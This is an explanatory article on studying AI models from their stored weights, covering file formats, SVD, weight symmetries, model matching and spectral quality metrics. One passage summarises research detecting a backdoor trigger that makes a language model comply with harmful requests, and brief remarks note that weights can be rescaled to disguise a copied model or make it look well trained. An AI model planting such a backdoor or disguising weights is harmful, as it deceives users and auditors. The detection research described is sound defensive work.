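# Comparing AI models from their stored weights without running them

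## What a stored model contains and what it leaves out

Weight-based analysis means studying a trained neural network from the numbers in its file, without running it. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition, whose constants start out random. Training adjusts those constants until the outputs become useful. The adjusted constants are the network's weights, also called parameters, and they make up most of the download when a company or university releases a model. Researchers study them to judge how well training went, work out what a component does, see what further training changed, and trace which models descend from which.

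The more familiar way to study a network is to run it and record the numbers it computes along the way. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compared the weights to a program's compiled instructions. They were surprised that researchers had so rarely looked at the weights beyond a network's first layer.

### Weights, activations and a forward pass

A network with two neurons can show the difference between the two approaches. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and, in a common simple design, replaces a negative total with zero. Both neurons here take the same two numbers, a and b, as inputs. Neuron 1 has the weights 1 and −1, so its total is a − b. Neuron 2 has the weights −1 and 1, so its total is b − a. The output adds the two neurons' results, each with a weight of 1, so the whole network consists of six weights.

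Given the input (5, 3), the network outputs 2: neuron 1 produces 2 and neuron 2 produces 0, because its total is −2. This run is called a forward pass, and the intermediate values 2 and 0 are called activations. On the input (3, 5), the weights stay the same but the activations change to 0 and 2, and the output is again 2.

The six weights are enough to work out by hand that the output is the distance between a and b for every possible pair, including pairs nobody has tried. But they don't show whether a is ever smaller than b in practice, so we can't tell from them whether neuron 2 ever produces anything other than zero. If a is always a day's highest temperature and b its lowest, for example, it never will.

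Multiplying the weights along each path from input to output and adding the results can hide an input's effect, because this skips the step that removes negative totals. Here, input a gets an overall weight of 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0, and so does b, which wrongly suggests that neither input affects the output. Voss and colleagues found the same cancellation in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. Some of its neurons detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. The multiplied-out weights from two layers back were close to zero because the two cases cancelled, although the earlier neurons had a strong influence in each case.

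### Once through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, which repeat the same block design many times. The notation here follows *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024), in which vectors are rows and matrices multiply them from the right.

A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token corresponds to one row of the embedding matrix W_E, and that row is a vector of d numbers. The residual stream starts as this vector at each position in the text, and every later layer reads from it and adds to it. According to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), d ranges from hundreds in small models up to tens of thousands in large ones.

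Each block begins with attention, which moves information between positions. An attention head has four matrices: query, key, value and output. For the vector x at the current position, and the matrix X of the vectors at this position and all earlier ones, the head computes

attention = softmax( x W_Q (X W_K)ᵀ / √d_h )

where d_h is the width of the head, often 64 or 128, and softmax turns a list of scores into positive shares that add up to one. The head then multiplies every vector in X by W_V and W_O, averages the results according to the shares, and adds the average to the residual stream. Leaving aside position information, which many models mix in at this step, W_Q and W_K matter only through their product, the query-key matrix W_QK. The same goes for W_V and W_O, whose product is the value-output matrix W_VO. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024)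 treats a head as just these two matrices; Ferrando and colleagues write W_OV for the second. As Elhage and colleagues stress, where a head takes information from is separate from what it does with it, and the outputs of different heads simply add up.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) comes after attention and is like the two-neuron network but larger. It multiplies the residual stream by W_in, applies a non-linear function g to each resulting number, and multiplies by W_out. A neuron's column in W_in sets what it responds to, and its row in W_out sets what it adds to the stream. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has numbers. In Llama and many other recent models, the MLP also has a "gate" matrix. After the last block, the unembedding matrix W_U turns the final vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities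 for the next token.

The right-hand column below gives the usual names in GGUF, a common format for model files.

| Symbol | Size | Role | Name in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| W_E | vocabulary × d | turns a token into a vector | token_embd |
| W_Q, W_K | d × d_h each | set where a head takes information from | attn_q, attn_k |
| W_V, W_O | d × d_h, d_h × d | set what the head adds | attn_v, attn_output |
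| W_QK = W_Q W_Kᵀ | d × d | query-key matrix | absent; the analyst multiplies it out |
| W_VO = W_V W_O | d × d | value-output matrix | absent; the analyst multiplies it out |
| W_in, W_out | d × d_ff, d_ff × d | into and out of the d_ff MLP neurons | ffn_up, ffn_down |
| W_U | d × vocabulary | turns the final vector into token scores | output |

Most of this is matrix multiplication, so an analyst can learn a lot from the weights alone. The exceptions are softmax, the function g, and a normalisation step that rescales the residual stream before it enters each layer. Their effects depend on the input. Elhage and colleagues, who studied small models with attention but no MLPs, point out that if the attention shares are held fixed, the token scores become a linear function of the input tokens. But computing the shares for a real text requires a forward pass.

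### Singular value decomposition

Matrices with millions of entries need to be summarized, and researchers throughout this field use singular value decomposition (SVD) to do it. SVD splits any matrix into ordered pairs of directions, one on the input side and one on the output side. Each pair has a strength, called its singular value.

For example, the matrix W with the rows (6, 4) and (8, −3) turns the input (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, into (0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 8, 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3) = (10, 0). It turns (0.8, −0.6), which also has length 1 and is at right angles to the first input, into (0, 5). These are the two pairs: W stretches one input direction tenfold and the other fivefold, and the two outputs are again at right angles. Every other input is a weighted sum of these two. The spectrum of W is the set of singular values {10, 5} or, in much of the literature, their squares 100 and 25,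 which are the eigenvalues of WᵀW. Keeping only the stronger pair gives the matrix with the rows (6, 0) and (8, 0), which is closer to W than any other matrix made of a single pair. This matrix has only one non-zero singular value, although it has two rows and two columns. Similarly, a query-key matrix for a head of width 64 has at most 64 non-zero singular values, however many rows and columns it has.

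The singular values leave out the directions. The matrix with the rows (10, 0) and (0, 5) has the same singular values as W but maps almost every input to a different output. Methods that compare only singular values therefore use much less information than methods that also compare directions.

### Inside the file

Hugging Face, which runs a large public site for sharing models, documents its widely used safetensors format in *Crate safetensors*. A safetensors file starts with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header is a text list of every tensor (an array of numbers, such as a matrix) with its name, number format, shape and position in the file. The numbers themselves follow, without gaps. The format has no place for program code. PyTorch's older default format, pickle, can run arbitrary code when a file is opened, which is a problem for anyone who wants to inspect a stranger's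 model without running anything.

Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* shows an entry from GPT-2, an early language model. The entry's name is h.10.ln_1.weight, its format is F32 (32-bit numbers), its shape is 768, and its start and end positions are 3,072 bytes apart. The entry therefore describes 768 normalisation weights, at four bytes each, in the block numbered 10. Its shape also shows that the model's residual stream is 768 numbers wide.

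GGUF puts more into a single file. Its specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, has fields for the architecture family, the number of blocks, the width of the residual stream, the number of attention heads and the tokenizer's vocabulary. With safetensors, this information is usually in separate files next to the weights. An analyst needs the number of heads to split a stored query matrix, which normally holds all the heads of a layer side by side, and needs the tokenizer to know which token each row of W_E represents. A few settings, such as the base frequency of the position encoding, also change the output even though they are not weights.

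Neither format includes the sequence of operations. The GGUF specification mentions a stored computation graph as a possible future extension, but for now the program that runs the model must include its own implementation of the architecture. Two files of the same model can also contain different numbers. For Llama models, the specification gives a routine that reorders the rows of attention matrices, which is a function-preserving change, and many files hold weights rounded to save space. The fields for naming a parent model are optional, and whoever makes the file fills them in.

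### Header, statistics, decomposition

The shallowest way to inspect a stored model is to read only its header. las7's *weight-inspect*, a small open tool, lists tensor names, shapes and number formats without loading any weights, and condenses the structure into a fingerprint. Different fingerprints mean different structures, but a shared fingerprint is weak evidence that two models are related, since two teams can train the same design separately and end up with identical headers.

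Reading a header requires little data transfer even for very large models, because a program can request just the first bytes of a remote file. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Out-00136.safetensors seems to be corrupted with only 16bytes*, a contributor investigated a failed conversion of GLM-5.2-FP8, a model stored in 141 files. The contributor read the header of one file, which avoided downloading about 5.36 GB, and found that it agreed with the model's published index. The model's configuration declares 78 ordinary layers, numbered 0 to 77, so the tensors with layer number 78 belong to an extra prediction component and would be miscounted as a 79th layer by someone using the names alone.

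A deeper inspection involves loading the numbers and computing statistics for each tensor. *weightlens*, another small open tool, reports the mean, standard deviation, extremes, norm (the square root of the sum of squares) and share of zeros. It also checks for signs of corruption, such as a tensor full of zeros or invalid values. The machine doesn't need enough memory for the whole model, because a program can load one tensor, or a slice of one, at a time, as Hugging Face's *Safetensors* shows.

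Such statistics do not depend on how the numbers are arranged. Swapping the 8 and the −3 in the bottom row of W leaves the mean, spread and norm unchanged, but moves the singular values from 10 and 5 to about 8.9 and 6.7. Scrambling every matrix in a language model this way would wreck the model without changing these statistics. Detecting the damage requires the deepest kind of inspection, which decomposes matrices or multiplies them together. This requires more computation, but not prohibitively more. In *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) computed spectra for seven types of matrix in every block, across collections of up to 499 models.

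### All inputs, but not the likely ones

Atkinson (2024) observes in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* that a network's weights and architecture fully specify its behaviour on every possible input. But the stored file doesn't record which inputs occur, so it doesn't show which internal states are common. A large singular value marks a direction that a matrix would amplify strongly, but the amplification never happens if the residual stream never points that way. Likewise, W_QK gives an attention score for any two vectors, but whether those vectors ever occur together at that layer depends on the text and how the earlier layers processed it.

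Single weights are even harder to interpret. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found explanations for a large fraction of individual weights in models whose training forced most weights to zero. This did not hold for ordinary, dense models. Atkinson, who is sympathetic to weight-based methods, grants that activations over a chosen dataset contain an enormous amount of information that it would be foolish to throw away.

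Activations depend on the inputs chosen, which may include few or no examples of the behavior of interest. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) examined a language model with a backdoor, a secret trigger phrase that makes it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. They recorded activations and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. This separated the triggered prompts from the rest when the data included 313 of them, but not when it included only 10, and a person looking for an unknown trigger has none. They also cite AxBench, a benchmark on which sparse autoencoders (tools that split activations into many rarely active features) had to detect concepts in text. The score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.702 to 0.239 when the share of examples containing the concept dropped from half to 1%. These results count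 against activation methods when the cases of interest are rare, but they don't establish that examining the weights will reveal the trigger.

Working from the file also takes less hardware than running the model. BLOOM, a large open model, has about 176 billion weights at two bytes each, or about 352 GB. Running it normally takes several specialised processors, whereas SVD needs only one matrix at a time. Working from the weights also makes it easier to compare many models. Zhang and colleagues mention hundreds of thousands on Hugging Face's site alone, with such different designs, sizes and specialities that no single set of test questions suits them all. One procedure on the weights can cover a large part of such a collection, but it requires the file, which outsiders don't have for models that a company offers only through its own service.

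A weight-only method needs no forward pass of the model under study. An activation-based method works from activations the analyst records while the model runs. In practice, few methods are purely one or the other. A method that starts from the weights but needs even a few forward passes is mixed. Zhong and Raghunathan's method is mixed because they find suspicious directions by applying SVD to the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and its base model's, then monitor the activations along those directions while the model runs.

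A method that needs no dataset may still need forward passes. Voss and colleagues label neurons with synthetic images that strongly activate them, and producing each image takes many forward passes, so the method is mixed. Multiplying stored matrices together is weight-only, even when W_E is one of them and the result covers the whole vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues also predict a model's benchmark scores from the known scores of models with similar spectra. This counts as weight-only because the model being predicted never runs, although someone had to run the other models to get their scores.

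## When different weights compute the same function

Subtracting one model's weights from another's, the obvious way to compare them, can give a large difference even when both models compute the same function. Suppose a second file stores the two-neuron network that computes the distance between a and b, but with the neurons in the opposite order, so that the neuron with input weights (−1, 1) comes first. The output is the same for every input, because the sum of the two neurons' results doesn't depend on their order. But subtracting the second file from the first gives 2, −2, −2 and 2 for the four input weights. This difference has length 4, which is more than the length of all six weights in either file (√6, or about 2.4). Averaging the two files makes every input weight zero, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input.

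Swapping the neurons is a function-preserving change, one that alters the weights but leaves the output the same for every input. As Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, such changes divide all possible weight settings into classes whose members all compute the same function. A training run reaches one member of a class rather than another by chance, depending on the random starting weights and the order of the data. Subtracting the weights of two separately trained models therefore mixes differences in what they compute with arbitrary differences in how they store it. Subtraction does make sense for a fine-tuned model and its base, because fine-tuning starts from a copy of the base's weights and normally leaves each neuron in its place.

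### Reordering and rescaling

An MLP layer computes g(x W_in) W_out. To reorder its neurons, multiply W_in from the right by a permutation matrix P, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. The function g treats each number separately, so it makes no difference whether the reordering happens before or after it:

g(x W_in P) Pᵀ W_out = g(x W_in) P Pᵀ W_out = g(x W_in) W_out

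When a neuron changes position, its bias (a constant added to its total) and gate weights, if it has them, move with it. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) counted about 10^3498 possible neuron orders for a network with three layers of 512 neurons, compared with roughly 10^82 atoms in the observable universe.

Attention heads can change places too, because a layer adds their outputs. A head's four matrices have to move together, which in a typical file means moving blocks of columns in W_Q, W_K and W_V and the matching blocks of rows in W_O.

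Rescaling works for neurons that use ReLU, the function that replaces negative totals with zero. For any positive c, ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z), so multiplying a neuron's input weights by c and dividing its output weights by c doesn't change what it contributes. For example, a neuron with input weights (1, 2) and output weight 3 has a total of 3 on the input (1, 1) and contributes 9. A neuron with input weights (10, 20) and output weight 0.3 has a total of 30 and also contributes 9, and the two match on every other input. But the sum of squared weights is 14 for the first neuron and about 500 for the second, so someone who treats large weights as a sign of importance would rank the second far above the first.

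Smooth functions such as GELU, which GPT-2 uses, don't allow this. The gated MLPs of Llama and similar models do, for a different reason. They compute (g(x W_gate) ⊙ x W_in) W_out, where ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. Because x W_in doesn't pass through g, multiplying a neuron's column in W_in by any non-zero number, even a negative one, and dividing its row in W_out by the same number leaves the output unchanged. The gate's weights must stay as they are. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) derives this along with most of the other changes described here.

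Networks that compute the same function can even have different numbers of neurons. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, note that a ReLU neuron can be split. For example, a neuron with input weights (1, 2) and output weight 3 can be replaced by two neurons that each have input weights (0.5, 1) and output weight 3. An attention head can be split in a similar way, into two heads that attend to the same positions and each produce a share of the original output.

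### Inside an attention head

Leaving position information aside, only the products W_QK and W_VO affect what a head does, so its four stored matrices can vary a great deal. For any invertible matrices M and N of size d_h × d_h,

(W_Q M)(W_K M⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = W_Q M M⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_QK

(W_V N)(N⁻¹ W_O) = W_VO

where M⁻ᵀ is the transpose of M's inverse. The simplest case doubles every query weight and halves every key weight. In a head of width 64, M and N each contain 4,096 freely chosen numbers, so a single entry of W_Q tells us nothing by itself. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) contrasts this with reordering heads. There are only finitely many orders, but M and N can vary continuously, so every head has an unbroken range of equivalent settings.

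*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) draws on an earlier proof that two plain attention layers that compute the same function differ only in the order of their heads and in the choice of M and N, apart from rare special cases such as two heads with the same W_QK. Adding position information to the input vectors, as the original transformer did, doesn't change this.

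Rotary position encoding (RoPE), which Llama and many other current models use, limits how the query and key weights can change without changing the attention scores. RoPE splits the d_h numbers of each query and key into pairs and treats each pair as a point in a plane. It then rotates each point by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. The attention score for vectors x and y becomes x W_Q R W_Kᵀ yᵀ, where the rotation R depends on the distance between the two tokens. Replacing W_Q with W_Q M and W_K with W_K(M⁻¹)ᵀ puts M to the left of R and M⁻¹ to its right, so they cancel only if M R = R M at every distance. Only matrices that rotate and rescale each plane separately meet this condition. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) derives that this leaves M with d_h free numbers, which for a head of width 64 means 64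 instead of 4,096.

RoPE doesn't change the values, so it doesn't restrict N. In models with grouped-query attention, where several query heads share one key head and one value head, the heads in a group must share the same N. *GaugeQuant* (2026) searches for equivalent weights that are easier to round. It uses the value-output freedom but not the query-key rotations that RoPE permits, because there are too few of them to help.

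### Rotating the residual stream

The largest change rotates the coordinates of the residual stream, which all layers share. If every layer used the rotated coordinates, the rotation should cancel. The obstacle is the normalisation step before each layer. In many recent models this is RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. The gains stretch some coordinates more than others, so applying them before a rotation generally gives a different result from applying them after it.

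The gains γ can be folded into the next matrix W by replacing W with diag(γ) W and setting the gains to 1. RMSNorm then only divides a vector by its size, which a rotation G doesn't change, so RMSNorm(xG) = RMSNorm(x) G. The model therefore computes the same function if we multiply every matrix that writes to the residual stream (W_E, W_O and W_out) by G on the right, and every matrix that reads from it (W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_in, any gate matrix and W_U) by Gᵀ on the left, because G Gᵀ cancels at each read. Ashkboos, Croci and colleagues (2024) introduced this in *SliceGPT* to compress models by deleting rows and columns. Li and Shen add that the whole stream can also be multiplied by a positive number, which RMSNorm then removes.

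Older models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the vector's entries. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes, this singles out the direction in which all entries are equal, so LayerNorm does not commute with arbitrary rotations. Building the subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream solves this by reducing LayerNorm to RMSNorm.

For a residual stream of width 4,096, G has about 8.4 million free numbers, so the 17th number in one model's stream has no particular connection to the 17th number in another's.

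### What happens to the spectrum

Reordering and rotation preserve the length of every vector, so they change a matrix's input or output directions but not how much it stretches them. If the SVD of W is U Σ Vᵀ, then Gᵀ W P = (GᵀU) Σ (PᵀV)ᵀ, which has the same singular values as W.

Rescaling a neuron can change the singular values of a weight matrix, while swapping neurons does not. The matrix in the earlier SVD example has rows (6, 4) and (8, −3) and singular values 10 and 5. If it is the W_in of two ReLU neurons, their input weights are the columns (6, 8) and (4, −3). Because these columns are at right angles, the singular values are the columns' lengths. Multiplying the second neuron's input weights by ten turns its column into (40, −30), which has length 50, so the singular values become 50 and 10. If the neuron's output weights are also divided by ten, the network still computes the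 same function. Statistics fitted to a spectrum, such as the tail exponent, can therefore change even when the function does not.

How much this matters depends on where the weights came from. Many training runs use weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights, which discourages lopsided scalings. For the neuron with weights (1, 2) and 3, that sum is 14, and rescaling can't bring it below about 13.4, so ordinary training with this penalty is unlikely to leave the sum at 500. But someone who wants to disguise a copied model could easily rescale its weights that far.

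An invertible change N inside a head also alters the singular values of the stored matrices. If N doubles every value vector, the singular values of W_V double and those of W_O halve. A less uniform N also changes the ratios between the singular values within each matrix.

| Change | Weights altered | Singular values of the stored matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering neurons | columns of W_in, rows of W_out | same |
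| Reordering heads | blocks of W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O | same |
| Rescaling a neuron | one column of W_in, one row of W_out | different |
| Invertible change inside a head | W_Q with W_K, or W_V with W_O | different in general, though W_VO keeps its own, as does W_QK |
| Folding in the gains | every matrix that follows a normalisation step | different |
| Rotating the residual stream, gains folded in | every matrix that reads or writes | same |

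### Matching neurons and heads

One way to remove the arbitrary differences is to reorder one model's neurons to match the other's. *Git Re-Basin* made this practical for networks without attention. Its weight-matching algorithm searches for the order of model B's neurons that makes B's weights as similar as possible to A's. For a single layer, with the others held fixed, this is like assigning each worker to a different job, a problem that fast methods can solve exactly. But a layer's order also affects the next layer's weights, and Ainsworth and colleagues proved that finding the best orders for all layers together is NP-hard. The algorithm therefore solves one layer at a time and repeats until nothing improves, which usually takes seconds to a few minutes.

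To test a match, researchers mix the two sets of weights in varying proportions and measure each mixture's loss, which is its error on test data. The loss barrier is the highest loss among the mixtures minus the average loss of the two original models. Matching needs only the weights, but this test requires running the mixtures. Two wide image-recognition networks, trained separately on CIFAR-10's small images, had no loss barrier after weight matching. On ImageNet, a much harder dataset, matching reduced the barrier by 67%. Narrow networks kept a clear barrier, which could mean that the search missed a good order or that the networks differed in more than the order of their neurons.

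Theus and colleagues extended weight matching to transformers by computing the best rotation of the residual stream with an SVD and pairing up heads by comparing W_QK and W_VO. For small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, plain averaging gave a barrier of 1.69 and weight matching gave 0.36. For small GPT-2-style language models, the barriers were 4.35 and 1.57. A second method, learned matching, starts from the weight-matching alignment and trains it on data to reduce the mixtures' loss. It lowered the barrier to 0.00 for the vision transformers and 0.41 for the language models. The order of neurons and heads barely changed during this training, and the improvement came mainly from small corrections to the rotation.

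Changes inside heads matter as well. Tran and colleagues retrained only the first attention layer of a model several times and matched the resulting layers without using data. Matching only the order of the heads left between 41% and 96% of the original barrier. When they also aligned the inside of each head, only 7% to 12% remained. But with complete models, they found barrier-free paths only on small datasets, and none on ImageNet or large text collections such as WikiText-103.

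Large pretrained models of the same shape are even harder to match. Li and Shen tested pairs of public Pythia language models, with one model in each pair trained on the original dataset and the other on a deduplicated version. Weight matching hardly helped, and in two cases it made the results worse. Their own learned method adjusts both models instead of one.

| Pythia model | Barrier without matching | Weight matching, no data | Li and Shen's learned method |
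|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 9.89 | 8.17 | 0.86 |
| 160M | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| 410M | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.37 |
| 1B | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |

The low barriers in the last column are weaker evidence of a hidden match than they look, because the method trains on WikiText, which also supplies the test. After matching, a 9:1 mixture of the two 1B models predicted WikiText better than either original did, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 13.0 against about 17.7. This suggests that training partly fitted the mixtures to WikiText, rather than just uncovering an existing correspondence. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the original 1B model scored 83.9% and the matched mixture 64.4%.

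Models of different widths can't be matched one to one. Theus and colleagues replaced the square rotation with a rectangular matrix that places the narrower model's stream inside the wider one, and tried it on vision transformers of widths 256 and 512. With both weight matching and learned matching, the loss rose noticeably for mixtures close to the smaller model. Learned matching found mixtures with no added loss, but only by shifting the proportions toward the larger model. In *Transport and Merge*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) handle differences in both width and depth by matching each neuron to a weighted combination of several others. They compute these combinations from recorded activations, so the method needs more than the stored weights.

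### Quantities that do not change

The second remedy is to compare only quantities that the arbitrary choices can't affect. W_QK and W_VO are the same for every choice of M and N, which is why Theus and colleagues treat them as the standard description of a head. This also works for LoRA, a fine-tuning method that stores a weight difference as the product of two thin matrices. *Weight Space Representation Learning via Neural Field Adaptation* proves that the inner dimension of these matrices can be reordered without changing their product.

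For a ReLU neuron, the length of its input weights times the length of its output weights also stays the same under rescaling. It is about 6.7 both for input weights (1, 2) with output weight 3 and for input weights (10, 20) with output weight 0.3. The product of W_in and W_out for the whole layer is not a good substitute, because opposite neurons cancel in that product, as they do in the two-neuron network.

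In models with RoPE, W_QK gives the attention score only for two vectors at the same position. If M mixes RoPE's rotation planes, W_QK stays the same but attention to every other position can change, so two heads with equal W_QK may behave differently. A complete comparison also has to include W_Q R W_Kᵀ at other distances, where R is the RoPE rotation for each distance.

These products solve only part of the problem for separately trained models of equal shape. Rotating the residual stream turns W_QK into Gᵀ W_QK G, so its entries still can't be compared between models. Rotation doesn't change its singular values, so those can be compared once the gains have been folded in. If the singular values of two heads differ, neither head is a rotated or internally rewritten copy of the other. Equal singular values don't prove that one is a copy, because heads with identical spectra may attend to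 entirely different things. Researchers who trace model lineages rely on this kind of invariance and test it on real collections of models.

W_QK matrices are also harder to compare when two models have different widths, because the matrices then differ in size. If both models use heads of the same width, an analyst can still compare the lists of non-zero singular values. But this compares only strengths, and it doesn't show which head in one model corresponds to which in the other.

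### The vocabulary as a shared frame

Two models that use the same tokenizer have one thing in common whatever their weights: row 500 of W_E stands for the same token in both. The third remedy uses the tokens as coordinates. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, multiply a model's matrices by its embedding matrix. For a head's query-key matrix, the result is W_E W_QK W_Eᵀ, which has one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary. Rotating the residual stream has no effect on it:

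(W_E G)(Gᵀ W_QK G)(W_E G)ᵀ = W_E W_QK W_Eᵀ

The choice of M has no effect either, because it cancels inside W_QK. Unlike a list of singular values, the token-by-token matrix keeps the directions, expressed as pairs of tokens. For GPT-2's 50,257 tokens it has about 2.5 billion entries, so analysts look only at the highest-scoring tokens or pairs.

Dar and colleagues tested the idea on separately trained models of equal shape. They compared the layers of two versions of BERT, an early language model, in token coordinates. The two versions had started from different random weights, but each layer in one was generally most similar to the layer at the same depth in the other. They also used the two embedding matrices to transfer a movie review classifier from a fine-tuned model to one that had only been pretrained. In 30% of cases, the result reached 70% accuracy without further training, compared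 with about 50% for random guessing. The shared coordinates therefore carry some information between models, but most transfers fell short of 70% accuracy.

The size of W_E W_QK W_Eᵀ depends only on the vocabulary, so this is the only one of the three remedies that gives full matrices of the same size for a narrow and a wide model without any matching. The entries may still differ in meaning. The cancellation is exact for two versions of one model, but for separately trained models the comparison assumes that their middle layers use token directions in similar ways. Dar and colleagues also leave out normalisation and biases. If the models have different tokenizers, the rows no longer line up, and at most the tokens that both vocabularies contain can be compared.

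## Judging a model by the spectrum of its weight matrices

Reordering neurons or rotating the residual stream leaves a matrix's singular values unchanged, so analysts can compare the spectra of separately trained models without aligning the models first. Charles Martin, a consultant, and Michael Mahoney, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, think that spectra also show how well training went. *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) presents their theory, heavy-tailed self-regularization. It starts from the observation that the singular values of a good network's weight matrices have a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that the largest values thin out slowly and a few are far larger than the rest. Regularization is anything that keeps a network from merely memorizing its training examples, and "self" means that ordinary training does this without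 anyone adding it.

Martin's open-source tool, WeightWatcher, measures the pattern from the stored weights alone. A reliable measure would be useful because people often work with models whose training and test data they can't see. The measures correlate with quality in several collections of models, but in others the correlation disappears or reverses.

### From a matrix to a tail exponent

The analysis treats each weight matrix separately. For a matrix W with N rows and M columns, where N is at least M, the first step is to compute X = WᵀW / N and make a histogram of its M eigenvalues, which are the squared singular values of W divided by N.

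The second step compares the histogram with that of a random matrix. According to the Marchenko-Pastur law, if the entries of a large matrix are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ², nearly all the eigenvalues of X lie between

σ²(1 − √(M/N))² and σ²(1 + √(M/N))²

The smallest version of GPT-2 has MLP matrices with 3,072 rows and 768 columns. If the entries of such a matrix W were random with variance 1, the eigenvalues of WᵀW/3,072 would lie between 0.25 and 2.25, according to the Marchenko–Pastur law. Networks start from random weights, so an untrained matrix fits the law, and eigenvalues far above the upper limit are a sign of training.

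*Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models* (2019) describes "5+1" phases of increasing departure from randomness in weight matrices. In the early phases, a few eigenvalues move outside the range expected of a random matrix, then separate from it as distinct spikes. In the heavy-tailed phase, no clear edge separates signal from noise. The extra phase, rank collapse, is a failure in which many of the matrix's eigenvalues fall to zero.

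The third step fits a power law to the tail, which means assuming that the density of eigenvalues near λ is proportional to λ^−α. If the tail exponent α is 2, doubling λ makes eigenvalues four times rarer. If α is 4, it makes them sixteen times rarer, so a smaller α means a heavier tail. A simple way to find α is the Hill estimator. With the n eigenvalues sorted from smallest to largest, it uses the k largest and compares each with the next one down:

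α = 1 + k / Σ ln(λ_i / λ_(n−k)), summed over the k largest eigenvalues

For the eigenvalues 1, 2, 4 and 8 with k = 2, the two largest are 4 and 8, and the next largest is 2. The sum is ln(4/2) + ln(8/2) = 0.693 + 1.386 = 2.079, so α = 1 + 2/2.079, or about 1.96. Multiplying all four eigenvalues by 100 does not change α, because the formula contains only ratios. The formula adds 1 because the share of eigenvalues above a given size falls more slowly than the density, with an exponent of α − 1 instead of α. The usual Pareto exponent is α − 1, as *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) explains.

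The estimate depends on k. For the same four eigenvalues, k = 1 gives 2.44 and k = 3 gives 1.72. A real matrix has hundreds or thousands of eigenvalues, which makes the estimate steadier, but the analyst must still choose where the tail begins. WeightWatcher's standard method tries many starting points and fits α for each by maximum likelihood. It keeps the starting point with the smallest Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the fitted and actual cumulative distributions. Other researchers use the Hill estimator directly. *ActTail* (2026), for example, applies it to each matrix in LLaMA2-7B to decide how many of the matrix's inputs a faster version of the model can skip.

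The last step averages α over the layers to give one number for the whole model.

Researchers agree less on what counts as a good value of α. Martin (2026), in *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning*, puts the optimum near 2 and associates smaller values with overfitting. Part of the argument is that when α is exactly 2, the eigenvalues between 1 and 10 add up to the same total as those between 10 and 100, and so on up the scale. When α is lower, the few largest eigenvalues dominate the total, and Martin reasons that the layer then depends too much on a handful of directions. Martin treats the optimum near 2 as an empirical rule with supporting arguments rather than a theorem.

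Many researchers consider a layer healthy if its α is between 2 and 6, but *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) gives the range as 2 to 4 and describes layers above 4 as under-trained and nearly random.

### Shape and scale

The tail exponent α measures the shape of a spectrum, while norms measure its scale, or how large the weights are overall. WeightWatcher also reports "weighted alpha", which combines shape and scale by multiplying α by the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue.

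| Measure | Kind | Eigenvalues 1, 2, 4, 8 | The same, times 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α (Hill, k = 2) | shape | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Squared Frobenius norm (sum of eigenvalues) | scale | 15 | 1,500 |
| Squared spectral norm (largest eigenvalue) | scale | 8 | 800 |
| Weighted alpha (α × log₁₀ of the largest) | both | 1.77 | 5.70 |

The scale of a ReLU network's weights is easy to manipulate without changing the network's output. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, point out that multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's by the same number can move a layer's norms or weighted alpha above or below any value without changing α. They add that averaging over the two layers doesn't prevent this. That is true for weighted alpha unless the two layers have the same α, but averaging the logarithms of the norms, as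 is common, cancels the two changes.

Uniform rescaling doesn't change the tail exponent α, but rescaling each neuron by a different amount can. If the columns of W_in are orthogonal, this can give the matrix any set of positive eigenvalues and therefore almost any α. Someone could do this deliberately to make a model look well trained.

### The 2021 study of public models

Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020) provide the best-known evidence in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, published in *Nature Communications* in 2021. They downloaded hundreds of pretrained models, computed norms and power-law measures from the weights, and compared these with test accuracies others had reported. They used no training or test data themselves.

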